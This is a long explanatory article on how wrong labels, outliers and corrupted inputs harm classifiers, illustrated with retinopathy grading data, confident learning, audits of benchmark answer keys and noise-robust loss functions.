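# Training and testing classifiers on wrong labels, outliers and corrupted inputs

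## What can be wrong with the data and how it harms a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs of eyes into stages of a disease. In supervised learning, developers build a classifier from a training set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a label that names its class. A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels. The finished classifier then sorts unlabelled inputs. Real training sets contain mistakes, and the inputs a classifier receives are sometimes damaged. Many researchers in statistics and machine learning study how much harm these faults do and how to limit it.

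Data can have three kinds of fault, which need separate treatment. A label is wrong when the recorded class differs from the true one. Outliers are training examples far from the pattern of the rest; some are errors and some are rare but valid cases. Input corruption occurs once the classifier is in use, when an input arrives blurred, noisy or badly compressed but its true class has not changed.

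Wrong labels, outliers and corrupted inputs all occur when doctors grade eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is among the leading causes of vision loss. The grades are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. One sign, a microaneurysm (a small bulge in a blood vessel), may fill one pixel or less of a 299-by-299-pixel image, according to *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). To keep the arithmetic short, the examples below use three classes: none, mild, and moderate or worse.

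### How a classifier learns from labels

A neural network computes one score for each class from a photograph. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2 for none, 1 for mild and 0 for moderate or worse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a number for how badly these probabilities fit the recorded label. The standard choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to that label. If the label is "none", the loss is 0.41. If it is "moderate or worse", the loss is 2.41. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

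R(f) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), recorded label 1) + … + loss(f(xₙ), recorded label n) ]

The formula uses only recorded labels because the true ones are unknown. Gradient descent lowers the average loss through many small adjustments to the network. Each training example pushes up the score of its recorded class, with a strength of one minus the probability the network already gives that class. In the eye example, the push is 0.33 for the label "none" and 0.91 for "moderate or worse". If the eye is healthy and a grader clicked the wrong box, the wrong label therefore moves the network almost three times as hard as the correct one would have.

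### Wrong labels

*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists several causes of wrong labels, including poor or insufficient information, expert mistakes, partly subjective classes, and errors in encoding or transmission. The share of examples with a wrong label is called the noise rate. How the errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the usual models of label noise.

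Symmetric noise is the simplest kind of label noise. With K classes and noise rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the other classes with probability δ/(K − 1). Some experiments instead draw the replacement from all K classes, including the true one, so with ten classes a nominal noise rate of 40% gives only 36% wrong labels. Under class-dependent noise, these probabilities can differ between true classes but are the same for every example within a class. The entry in row i and column j of the transition matrix T is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j, so each row adds up to one.

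Krause and colleagues published the counts for a real matrix. Three ophthalmologists graded a set of photographs, and three retina specialists graded the same set and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Taking the consensus as the truth and the ophthalmologists' majority vote as the recorded label gives this for 1,810 photographs:

| True class | Recorded "none" | Recorded "mild" | Recorded "moderate or worse" |
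|---|---|---|---|
| None (1,475) | 0.971 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Mild (125) | 0.536 | 0.304 | 0.160 |
| Moderate or worse (210) | 0.095 | 0.067 | 0.838 |

The noise rate is 9%, but more than two thirds of the mild cases have a wrong label, and most of those labels mark the eye as healthy. Symmetric noise at the same rate would put 0.91 on the diagonal of the noise matrix and 0.045 everywhere else.

This difference determines whether more data can help. Under symmetric noise, the true class remains the most frequent label for each kind of photograph as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is two thirds for three classes. The classifier with the fewest errors against the recorded labels is then also the best one against the true labels. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this property immunity. The noise in the eye matrix does not have it. If every mild case had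 the error probabilities in the middle row, the classifier that best matched the recorded labels would classify mild disease as healthy, even with unlimited photographs.

Mild cases are not all equally likely to be mislabelled. Krause and colleagues examined 193 disagreements between the vote and the consensus, and attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms and 39 to artefacts, such as dust on a lens that resembles a lesion. A photograph with one faint microaneurysm is surely easier to get wrong than one with a dozen. When the probabilities of wrong labels depend on the example itself, the noise is called instance-dependent, and each photograph in effect has its own matrix. Islam and colleagues produce this noise deliberately by damaging images and having a pool of classifiers label them. For instance, adding speckles to a handwritten 5 closes its gaps until 8 becomes the plausible reading. Blur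 in a training photograph can therefore also cause a wrong label.

The most obvious harm is lower accuracy, and Frénay and Kabán trace proofs of it for simple linear classifiers back to the 1960s. They also note that training may need more examples, the fitted models may become more complex, and estimates of how common each class is may be wrong. In the eye data, for example, 6.9% of the photographs show mild disease, but only 4.6% are labeled that way by vote.

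Wrong labels in a test set can hide a real improvement. When Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.952 to 0.984, measured against the specialists' consensus. The gain was slight when measured against a simple majority vote of the same specialists.

### Outliers and contamination

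Some training examples have no correct label. Every image in EyePACS, a large public collection of eye photographs, has a grade from a single clinician, but *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) cites an estimate that 25% of the images are too badly focused or exposed for an expert to grade. *Combining Fine- and Coarse-Grained Classifiers for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2020) excluded 657 completely uninterpretable images before training its model. A black frame labelled "mild" is a useless outlier. Proliferative disease, the most dangerous grade, can also look like an outlier because it is rare. Krause and colleagues had 16 such photographs among 1,813, and a rule that discards unusual images may discard them.

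The standard mathematical description comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. Instead of drawing all examples from the good distribution P, the world draws them from a mixture:

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q

Here ε is the fraction of the data that is contaminated, and Q can be any distribution. Symmetric label noise is a mild special case in which Q consists of ordinary photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels. The general model is much harsher because the bad examples can be arbitrarily strange. For example, if 99 measurements are 10 and one is 10,000, the mean is 109.9 and the median is 10. A larger stray value could raise the mean without limit but would leave the median unchanged. Average cross-entropy has the same weakness as the mean because the loss on a single example has no upper limit.

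### Corrupted inputs in use

Even a classifier trained on perfect labels will be given bad photographs when it is used. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, reports that 3% to 24% of images are ungradable, with cataracts and small pupils among the causes. Images with milder damage may not be rejected, and the classifier is less accurate on them. *Look at What Matters* (2026) measures agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An ordinarily trained model scored 0.648 on photographs from unfamiliar sources, and its score fell by 0.053 with blur, 0.059 at half resolution and 0.065 with sensor noise.

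A classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty may fall when bad data causes it to make more errors. In the experiments of *RetinaGuard* (2026), a screening system for several retinal diseases, severe blur raised the rate of unsafe errors to 72.0%, while the model's estimate of its risk fell from 0.357 on clean images to 0.125.

Dust, blur and tired graders cause faults by accident, whereas an attacker chooses faults for their effect, either by planting training examples that teach a particular error or by altering an input just enough to change the output. Dust falls without regard to the classifier, so testing on a sample of ordinary photographs gives a fair estimate of the harm it does, but not of the harm an attacker could do by searching for the worst case. Huber's model allows any Q, so a guarantee under it also holds against an attacker who fixes Q in advance, though not against one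 who inspects the training set and then deletes or alters chosen examples. What follows deals mainly with random and careless faults.

### Memorisation and early learning

A large network can reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks on them. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy was therefore the same for a useful classifier and a useless one. Fitting individual labels rather than a pattern that holds for new examples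 is called memorisation.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples. When some training labels were random, accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation without much hindering the learning of general patterns. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives the usual explanation. Correct examples of a class share features, so their adjustments to the network add up, while adjustments from random wrong labels point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel.

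Later work has sharpened both findings. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves the two-stage order for a two-layer network on simplified data with two classes. At the end of the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, it fits a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' label-flipping probabilities. If 20% of labels are flipped in each class, the test error is at least 10%. The theorem assumes that test inputs share some irrelevant features with the training inputs, so this figure does not carry over directly to other data.

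Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the clearest recent measurements. They trained a small network on 60,000 handwritten digits with symmetric noise, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), ten times at each noise rate:

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy |
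|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96.3% |

A classifier trained on digits with a label noise rate of 40% was better at epoch 5 than at the end of training, although its training accuracy at epoch 5 was only 59%. Accuracy was scored against the recorded labels, so the classifier was marked wrong when it gave the true class for a mislabelled digit, as it did for 96% of them. By the end, it had memorised 98% of the wrong labels and got a third of new digits wrong.

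Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks trained on modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels slightly faster at the very start, as did a network trained on handwritten digits. They computed each adjustment from the whole training set, whereas Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256, which is closer to common practice. A model can also memorise wrong labels and still perform well on new data. The language models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) learned addition from examples that included wrong sums. They first gave the right answers even to the mislabelled problems, then memorised the wrong answers, and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

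For a classifier like the one in the table, the practical response is early stopping, which means ending the training near the peak. The peak is hard to find without true labels. In the digit experiments, waiting until the training loss levelled off, or until the last epoch, lowered test accuracy by between 12 and 66 percentage points. A small set of trustworthy labels solves much of this problem. When Krause and colleagues retrained an earlier retinopathy model, they chose when to stop by checking the model's score on 3,737 photographs with consensus grades, compared with the 1.6 million photographs they had collected for training.

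Poor images also weaken a network's tendency to learn correct labels before wrong ones. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *QMix* that a network for retinal disease fitted the correctly labelled photographs first, then the mislabelled ones of poor quality, and last the mislabelled sharp ones, presumably because a bad photograph contains little that contradicts its label. Rare but valid cases are also at risk when training stops early, because few other examples share their features and the network may not have learned them yet.

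Early stopping should also do little against a mistake that graders make consistently. The experiments above used random errors, which share no pattern. But in the eye matrix, "none" is the most common label on photographs of mild disease, and a network could learn this pattern in the first few epochs along with the correct ones. The training curve would look normal, and only a check of the labels would reveal the problem.

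## Estimating how many labels are wrong, and which

Checking labels starts with experts relabeling a random sample. The share of labels they change is an estimate of the noise rate. Software can then rank the remaining examples so that reviewers see the most suspicious ones first. The sample has to come first because the ranking usually relies on a classifier trained on the same doubtful labels, and reviewers can estimate how many errors the ranking misses only from the sample.

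### Relabelling a random sample

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 graded eye photographs. Specialists regrade 400 of them, drawn at random, without seeing the recorded labels, and they disagree with 36. The estimated noise rate p is 36/400, or 9%. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.09 × 0.91/400) = 0.0143

and the 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6.2% to 11.8%. The collection therefore probably contains between 6,200 and 11,800 wrong labels. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many photographs.

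This formula fails when errors are very rare. If the specialists had found none, it would give an interval of zero width. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method instead sets the upper limit at the noise rate that would give a sample of 400 only a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.75%. *VeRA* (2026) reports a limit of this kind, 1.4%, after experts found no errors in 209 computer-generated mathematics problems. But some problems were variants from the same family and shared the program that computed their answers, so one bug could make several answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raised the limit to 2.0%. The same difficulty arises when a sample includes several photographs of one patient.

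The overall error rate is also a poor guide to the rate in a minority class. Only about 28 of the 400 photographs would show mild disease. If 19 of those had wrong labels, roughly the share that Krause and colleagues found, the interval for the error rate among mild cases would run from about a half to more than four fifths. Drawing extra photographs recorded as "mild" would be of limited help, because most mislabelled mild cases are recorded as "none".

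None of these intervals allows for mistakes by the experts. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists, and disagreement rates near 25% between them on some tasks. If a single specialist is wrong on 4% of photographs, independently of the recorded labels, a true noise rate of 5% would look like nearly 9%. It is therefore worth paying two or more experts to judge each example separately and then settle their disagreements.

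Even a large, careful sample can underestimate how many labels are wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes how volunteer students reviewed all 400,000 pages in a standard collection of scanned documents over about two years. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and fall into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. An earlier sample of 16,000 training pages had put the noise rate at 8.1%. The full review found 9.0% by the same definition, a difference about twice the sampling error. One possible cause is that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many pages. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation".

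### Confident learning

The hospital still has 99,600 unchecked photographs. A popular way to rank them is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (*Confident Learning*, 2019) released with a free software package, cleanlab. The method needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's probabilities, and has four steps.

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three, compute its class probabilities for the fourth, and rotate until every example has probabilities from a classifier that never trained on it. Without this step, a network that had memorised the wrong labels would agree with them. Near-duplicates belong in the same part for the same reason.
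2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable; if there are none, leave the example out. Count the results in a table of recorded label against likely true label. Examples off the diagonal are the suspected errors.
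4. Scale each row of the table up to the number of examples with that recorded label, which gives an estimate of the noise rate and the transition matrix. Then rank the suspected errors by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class, lowest first.

Here is the calculation for ten photographs and two classes:

| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of healthy | Probability of disease | Likely true label |
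|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Healthy | 0.95 | 0.05 | Healthy |
| B | Healthy | 0.95 | 0.05 | Healthy |
| C | Healthy | 0.95 | 0.05 | Healthy |
| D | Healthy | 0.93 | 0.07 | Healthy |
| E | Healthy | 0.80 | 0.20 | Left out |
| F | Healthy | 0.52 | 0.48 | **Disease** |
| G | Disease | 0.25 | 0.75 | Disease |
| H | Disease | 0.40 | 0.60 | Disease |
| I | Disease | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left out |
| J | Disease | 0.90 | 0.10 | **Healthy** |

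The threshold for "healthy" is the average of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.52, which is 0.85. The threshold for "disease" is the average of 0.75, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10, which is 0.45. Photograph F reaches only the disease threshold and J only the healthy one, so both labels are suspect. J comes first in the queue because its margin is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, while F's is 0.04.

The healthy row of the table has four likely correct labels and one likely error. Scaling this row from five examples to six gives 1.2 errors. The disease row has two likely correct labels and one likely error, and scaling it from three examples to four gives 1.33 errors. The total is 2.53 errors in 10 examples, an estimated noise rate of about 25%.

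A simpler rule would flag every example whose most probable class differs from its label. Here it would flag I and J and miss F. The thresholds correct for the low probabilities that the classifier gives to disease. A classifier that had perfectly learned the eye matrix from the previous section would give every photograph of mild disease a probability of 0.54 for "none" and 0.30 for "mild". The thresholds would be 0.94 and 0.16. Confident learning would flag every mild case recorded as healthy, because it would reach only the "mild" threshold, even though most mild cases carry the label "none". The simpler rule would flag none of these cases, because their most probable class matches their label.

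Northcutt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The method finds exactly the wrong labels if the noise is class-dependent, if each label is more likely to be given to an example of its own class than to an example of any other, and if the classifier's probabilities are close enough to the true ones. The first condition is the doubtful one. A photograph with one faint microaneurysm probably gets almost the same probabilities as a healthy eye, and the method would then miss its wrong label.

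### Ten test sets in 2021

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They showed flagged examples to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated share of wrong labels in a test set averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches).

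That average is a lower bound, since the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the first estimate was 5.8%. Experts then reviewed 1,934 images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Confident learning had flagged 11% of the images, so the overall rate is 0.11 × 41% + 0.89 × 16%, or about 19%. In more than half of the errors in unflagged images, however, the recorded label and another class both fitted the picture. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a recorded label that was plainly worse than the alternative.

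Correcting the test labels did not change the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, although later papers, including Larson and Leach's, often cite this work as evidence that correction reorders the models on a leaderboard. The ranking changed only on the mislabelled images, where NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. By deleting correctly labelled images, Northcutt and colleagues also calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. They suggest that large models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. The selection of images may also have contributed to this reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the images, and an image entered this subset only if the workers preferred the alternative label that the ResNet-50 had suggested, which favours models that make similar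 errors.

### Audits of 2025 and 2026

The full review of the scanned documents found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and another seventh fitted more than one. The noise rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31% for letters.

Reference answers serve as the labels in benchmarks for language models, and some of them are wrong too. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a long-used multiple-choice test, contain errors. Harder questions seem to have worse answer keys. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be difficult for AI. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions concerned the wording or the worked solution, so these counts do not give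 a noise rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

Several audits examined only questions that strong models failed. This is efficient, but the resulting error rates do not apply to a whole benchmark, because the auditors picked the suspicious cases. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 152 such failures on three benchmarks drawn from public sources. The question, the key or the automatic grader was at fault in 148 of them, and the model was wrong in only four. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of 138 audited programming tasks had serious flaws, although three experts had approved each task before release. These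 tasks came from a set of 500, so the flawed ones make up at least 16% of it.

Disagreement between models can also replace the classifier that confident learning needs. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. On a sound question, more capable models match the answer key more often. The key is suspect if a curve that falls with ability fits the answers better than one that rises. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were judged to have a wrong key. One language model made that judgement by compiling the judgements of several others, so a mistake common to strong models would count as a detected error in the key. Some of the errors had come unchanged from older benchmarks.

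When AI systems review labels, the error count depends on how many of them must agree. For a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 label errors according to one AI judge, 118 confirmed by at least two of three judges, and 38 confirmed by all three. Human checks are often small. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 26.6% of the answers in MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven of their reviews. By the exact method above, that result is still compatible with the audit being right only 65% of the time.

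These audits also differ in how much removing suspect items changed model rankings. An AI-run audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) removed 125 doubtful medical questions, which raised every model's score by two to three points but left the order of twelve models almost unchanged. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found clear shifts in public leaderboards after removing flagged tasks.

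### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

To study human errors, researchers need images with both a trusted label and labels from ordinary annotators. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, made two such datasets by paying online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, at three cents per ten images. One worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image, first choosing a broad group and then a class within it.

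| Label set | How it was made | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's label | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | A wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | One worker's label | 40.2% |

The "Worst" set is noisier than any set of labels the workers produced, because building it required using the true labels to select wrong ones. CIFAR-100N has the same noise rate without this selection.

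Workers mostly confused similar classes. They mislabelled trucks as automobiles, or the reverse, in 25–30% of cases, and confused snakes and worms in about 20%. To test whether errors also depend on the individual image, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar appearance. If errors depended only on the class, the mix of recorded labels would be about the same in all five clusters. The mix differed between clusters, while artificial labels drawn from the same transition matrix showed no such differences. The reported p-value, about 10⁻³⁶, probably overstates the certainty because the test reused the same images ten times, but the label mixes do differ visibly.

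Annotators sometimes share a mistake, so a unanimous vote does not prove that a label is correct. In the published percentages, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, but all three gave the official label on only 59.79%. They therefore agreed on a different class for 0.48% of the images, or about 240. If each worker had erred independently and chosen among the nine wrong classes at random, there would be about three such images. The workers may be right about some of the 240, since the 2021 estimate is that at least 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong.

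### Missed errors and false alarms

Confident learning does well on these datasets. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), its estimates of the noise rate in CIFAR-10 ranged from 70% to 101% of the true rate, across human and artificial noise, and 92–97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. For CIFAR-100N, it estimated a noise rate of 34.7%, compared with a true rate of 41.3%.

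The results on the scanned documents are far worse. Larson and Leach ran the method with eleven different classifiers on 40,000 test pages, of which 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. The method's estimates of that share ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. Only 40–57% of the pages it flagged had a wrong label, and it found just 10–23% of all the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the classifier disagreed with the label found more of them, 23–38%, and was right nearly as often. The method probably did badly because the errors follow a pattern. Of the "letters" that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, and a classifier trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify memos as letters. The most accurate of the eleven classifiers found the fewest errors, presumably because it had best learned the archive's labelling patterns, including the wrong ones. The method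 would probably do as badly on a hospital's labels if the graders all overlooked the same faint lesions.

False alarms come mostly from hard or unusual examples. The 2021 audit flagged a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled "airplane", and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. False alarms are also more common when errors are rare. In the original CIFAR-10 test set, workers upheld 221 of the 275 flagged labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 images flagged by confident learning were not the ones that people find hard to label. Switching to another detector may not help, since *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method was best on every dataset. Many mislabelled examples lie near the boundary between classes, as do difficult examples with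 correct labels.

A person should therefore check each flagged example before anyone deletes or changes it. Automatic deletion could remove much of a minority class such as proliferative retinopathy. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged examples, as the ImageNet experts did, because the unflagged examples can contain more errors in total than the flagged ones.

Some examples have no single true label, so "wrong" is not well defined for them. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man". One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam depends on how many load cycles count as the limit in a fatigue test. The answer key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard. A majority vote or a specialists' consensus would give each of these examples one label and hide the disagreement. Reviewers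 can instead mark them as "several labels fit" or "no label fits" and publish the share of each. The document review did this, although its 10.5% noise rate includes both groups. Another option is to keep all the votes, as CIFAR-10H does with about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Readers can then distinguish a photograph that divides people from one that a single careless worker got wrong.

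## Choosing a loss function that tolerates wrong labels

Reviewers rarely have time to check every label, so most training sets keep some wrong ones. The easiest remedy is to replace cross-entropy with a robust loss, which is designed to limit how much wrong labels change the trained classifier. This takes a few lines of code and requires neither a second network nor an estimate of the transition matrix. A theorem supports the approach, but a classifier trained with the simplest loss that meets the theorem's conditions can fail to learn even from correct labels. Much of the later research addresses this problem.

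### The symmetry condition

Take K classes and symmetric noise at rate η. Let L(k) be the loss for one photograph if its label is k, and let y be its true class. By the definition of symmetric noise, the expected loss is

(1 − η) × L(y) + η/(K − 1) × [sum of L(k) over the other classes]

A loss is symmetric if L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) equals the same constant C whatever the classifier outputs. The sum in brackets is then C − L(y), and the expected loss becomes

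(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × L(y) + ηC/(K − 1)

Now average over all photographs. The noisy risk is the expected loss against the recorded labels, and the clean risk is the expected loss against the true ones:

noisy risk = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean risk + ηC/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every classifier, and the factor before the clean risk is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. The classifier with the lowest noisy risk therefore also has the lowest clean risk. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, credit this result to Aritra Ghosh and co-workers, who published it for two classes in 2015 and for any number of classes in 2017. For class-dependent noise, Ghosh's group also had to assume that the best classifier has a clean risk of zero.

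Mean absolute error is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities and the targets, which are 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest. If p is the probability of the recorded class, the total is 2(1 − p), and most papers drop the factor of 2. Adding 1 − p over all K possible labels always gives K − 1, because the probabilities add up to one.

Cross-entropy is not symmetric. For the eye photograph with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the losses for the three possible labels add up to 4.2. With more confident probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the losses add up to 9.2. Under label noise, cross-entropy therefore contains an extra penalty on confident predictions.

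The theorem describes expected losses, as if data were unlimited, and in that setting cross-entropy also ranks the true class first under moderate symmetric noise. With ten classes and 40% noise, the output that minimises expected cross-entropy assigns 0.6 to the true class and 0.044 to each of the others. With a finite training set, however, a network can memorise every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Its training loss is then zero under both cross-entropy and mean absolute error, so symmetry alone does not rule out memorisation. In practice, mean absolute error slows memorisation because it produces only small gradients on examples whose recorded labels the network gives low probability.

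### Weighting doubtful examples

The slope of a loss at p determines how strongly an example counts. For cross-entropy, the slope has size 1/p, so an example whose recorded label has probability 0.01 has a weight of 100. For mean absolute error the weight is always 1, up to scale. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, lies between them:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

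Generalized cross-entropy is the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error. In the gradient of the loss, each example's gradient of p is weighted by p^(q−1), which is about 4 for q = 0.7 and p = 0.01.

These weights apply to changes in the probability, but training changes the scores that go into the softmax function. The push on the recorded class's score is the weight times p(1 − p). Here are both, with the push in brackets:

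| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 (0.99) | 4.0 (0.039) | 1 (0.0099) |
| 0.1 | 10 (0.90) | 2.0 (0.18) | 1 (0.09) |
| 0.5 | 2 (0.50) | 1.2 (0.31) | 1 (0.25) |
| 0.9 | 1.1 (0.10) | 1.03 (0.093) | 1 (0.09) |

With cross-entropy, the wrong label "moderate or worse" on the healthy eye had a stronger effect on training than the correct label, but with mean absolute error its effect was weaker, at 0.08 compared with 0.22 for the correct label.

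The drawback of mean absolute error is underfitting. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each of them a probability of about 0.01, so at the start the gradient of mean absolute error is about a hundred times smaller than that of cross-entropy on every example, including the correctly labelled ones. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks on correct labels, cross-entropy reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and mean absolute error reached 88.8%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.3% and 16.7%. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, mean absolute error did better, with 84.3% against 69.7% for cross-entropy. The comparison somewhat disadvantages mean absolute error because the learning rate was the same for every loss, and a higher one would offset some of the effect of its smaller gradient.

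A low probability for the given label can also mean that the example is difficult or belongs to a minority class. A correctly labelled photograph of proliferative retinopathy that the network misclassifies produces the same small gradient as a mislabelled one.

### Compromises from 2018 to 2023

Generalised cross-entropy is exactly symmetric only at q = 1, but it comes close at lower values. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum of the losses over all labels stays between 11.4 and 12.9. For cross-entropy, the same sum ranges from 23 to infinity.

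Symmetric cross-entropy (2019) adds a second term in which the prediction and the label trade places. That term turns out to be a multiple of mean absolute error, so the loss is

a × (−ln p) + b × (1 − p)

Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy is not symmetric in the sense of the theorem. Its weight, a/p + b, still grows without limit as p approaches 0, which may be why it often behaves like ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

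In 2020, Xingjun Ma and co-workers found a way to make any loss symmetric, by dividing it by its sum over all labels:

normalised loss = L(y) / [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)]

The normalised losses always add up to one. In the eye example, normalised cross-entropy is 0.41/4.2, or 0.10, for the label "none" and 0.57 for "moderate or worse". This loss underfits as well, so Ma's group combined two kinds of loss:

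active-passive loss = α × active loss + β × passive loss

An active loss, such as normalised cross-entropy, explicitly raises only the probability of the recorded class. A passive loss, such as mean absolute error, also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes. The distinction is partly notational, since the other classes' probabilities add up to one minus that of the recorded class, but combining the two kinds of loss helps. In Hu and Ma's experiments (*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, 2026), normalised cross-entropy alone reached 29.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, and adding mean absolute error raised this to 68.0%. Active negative loss (2023) replaces mean absolute error with another normalised passive loss and usually does a little better.

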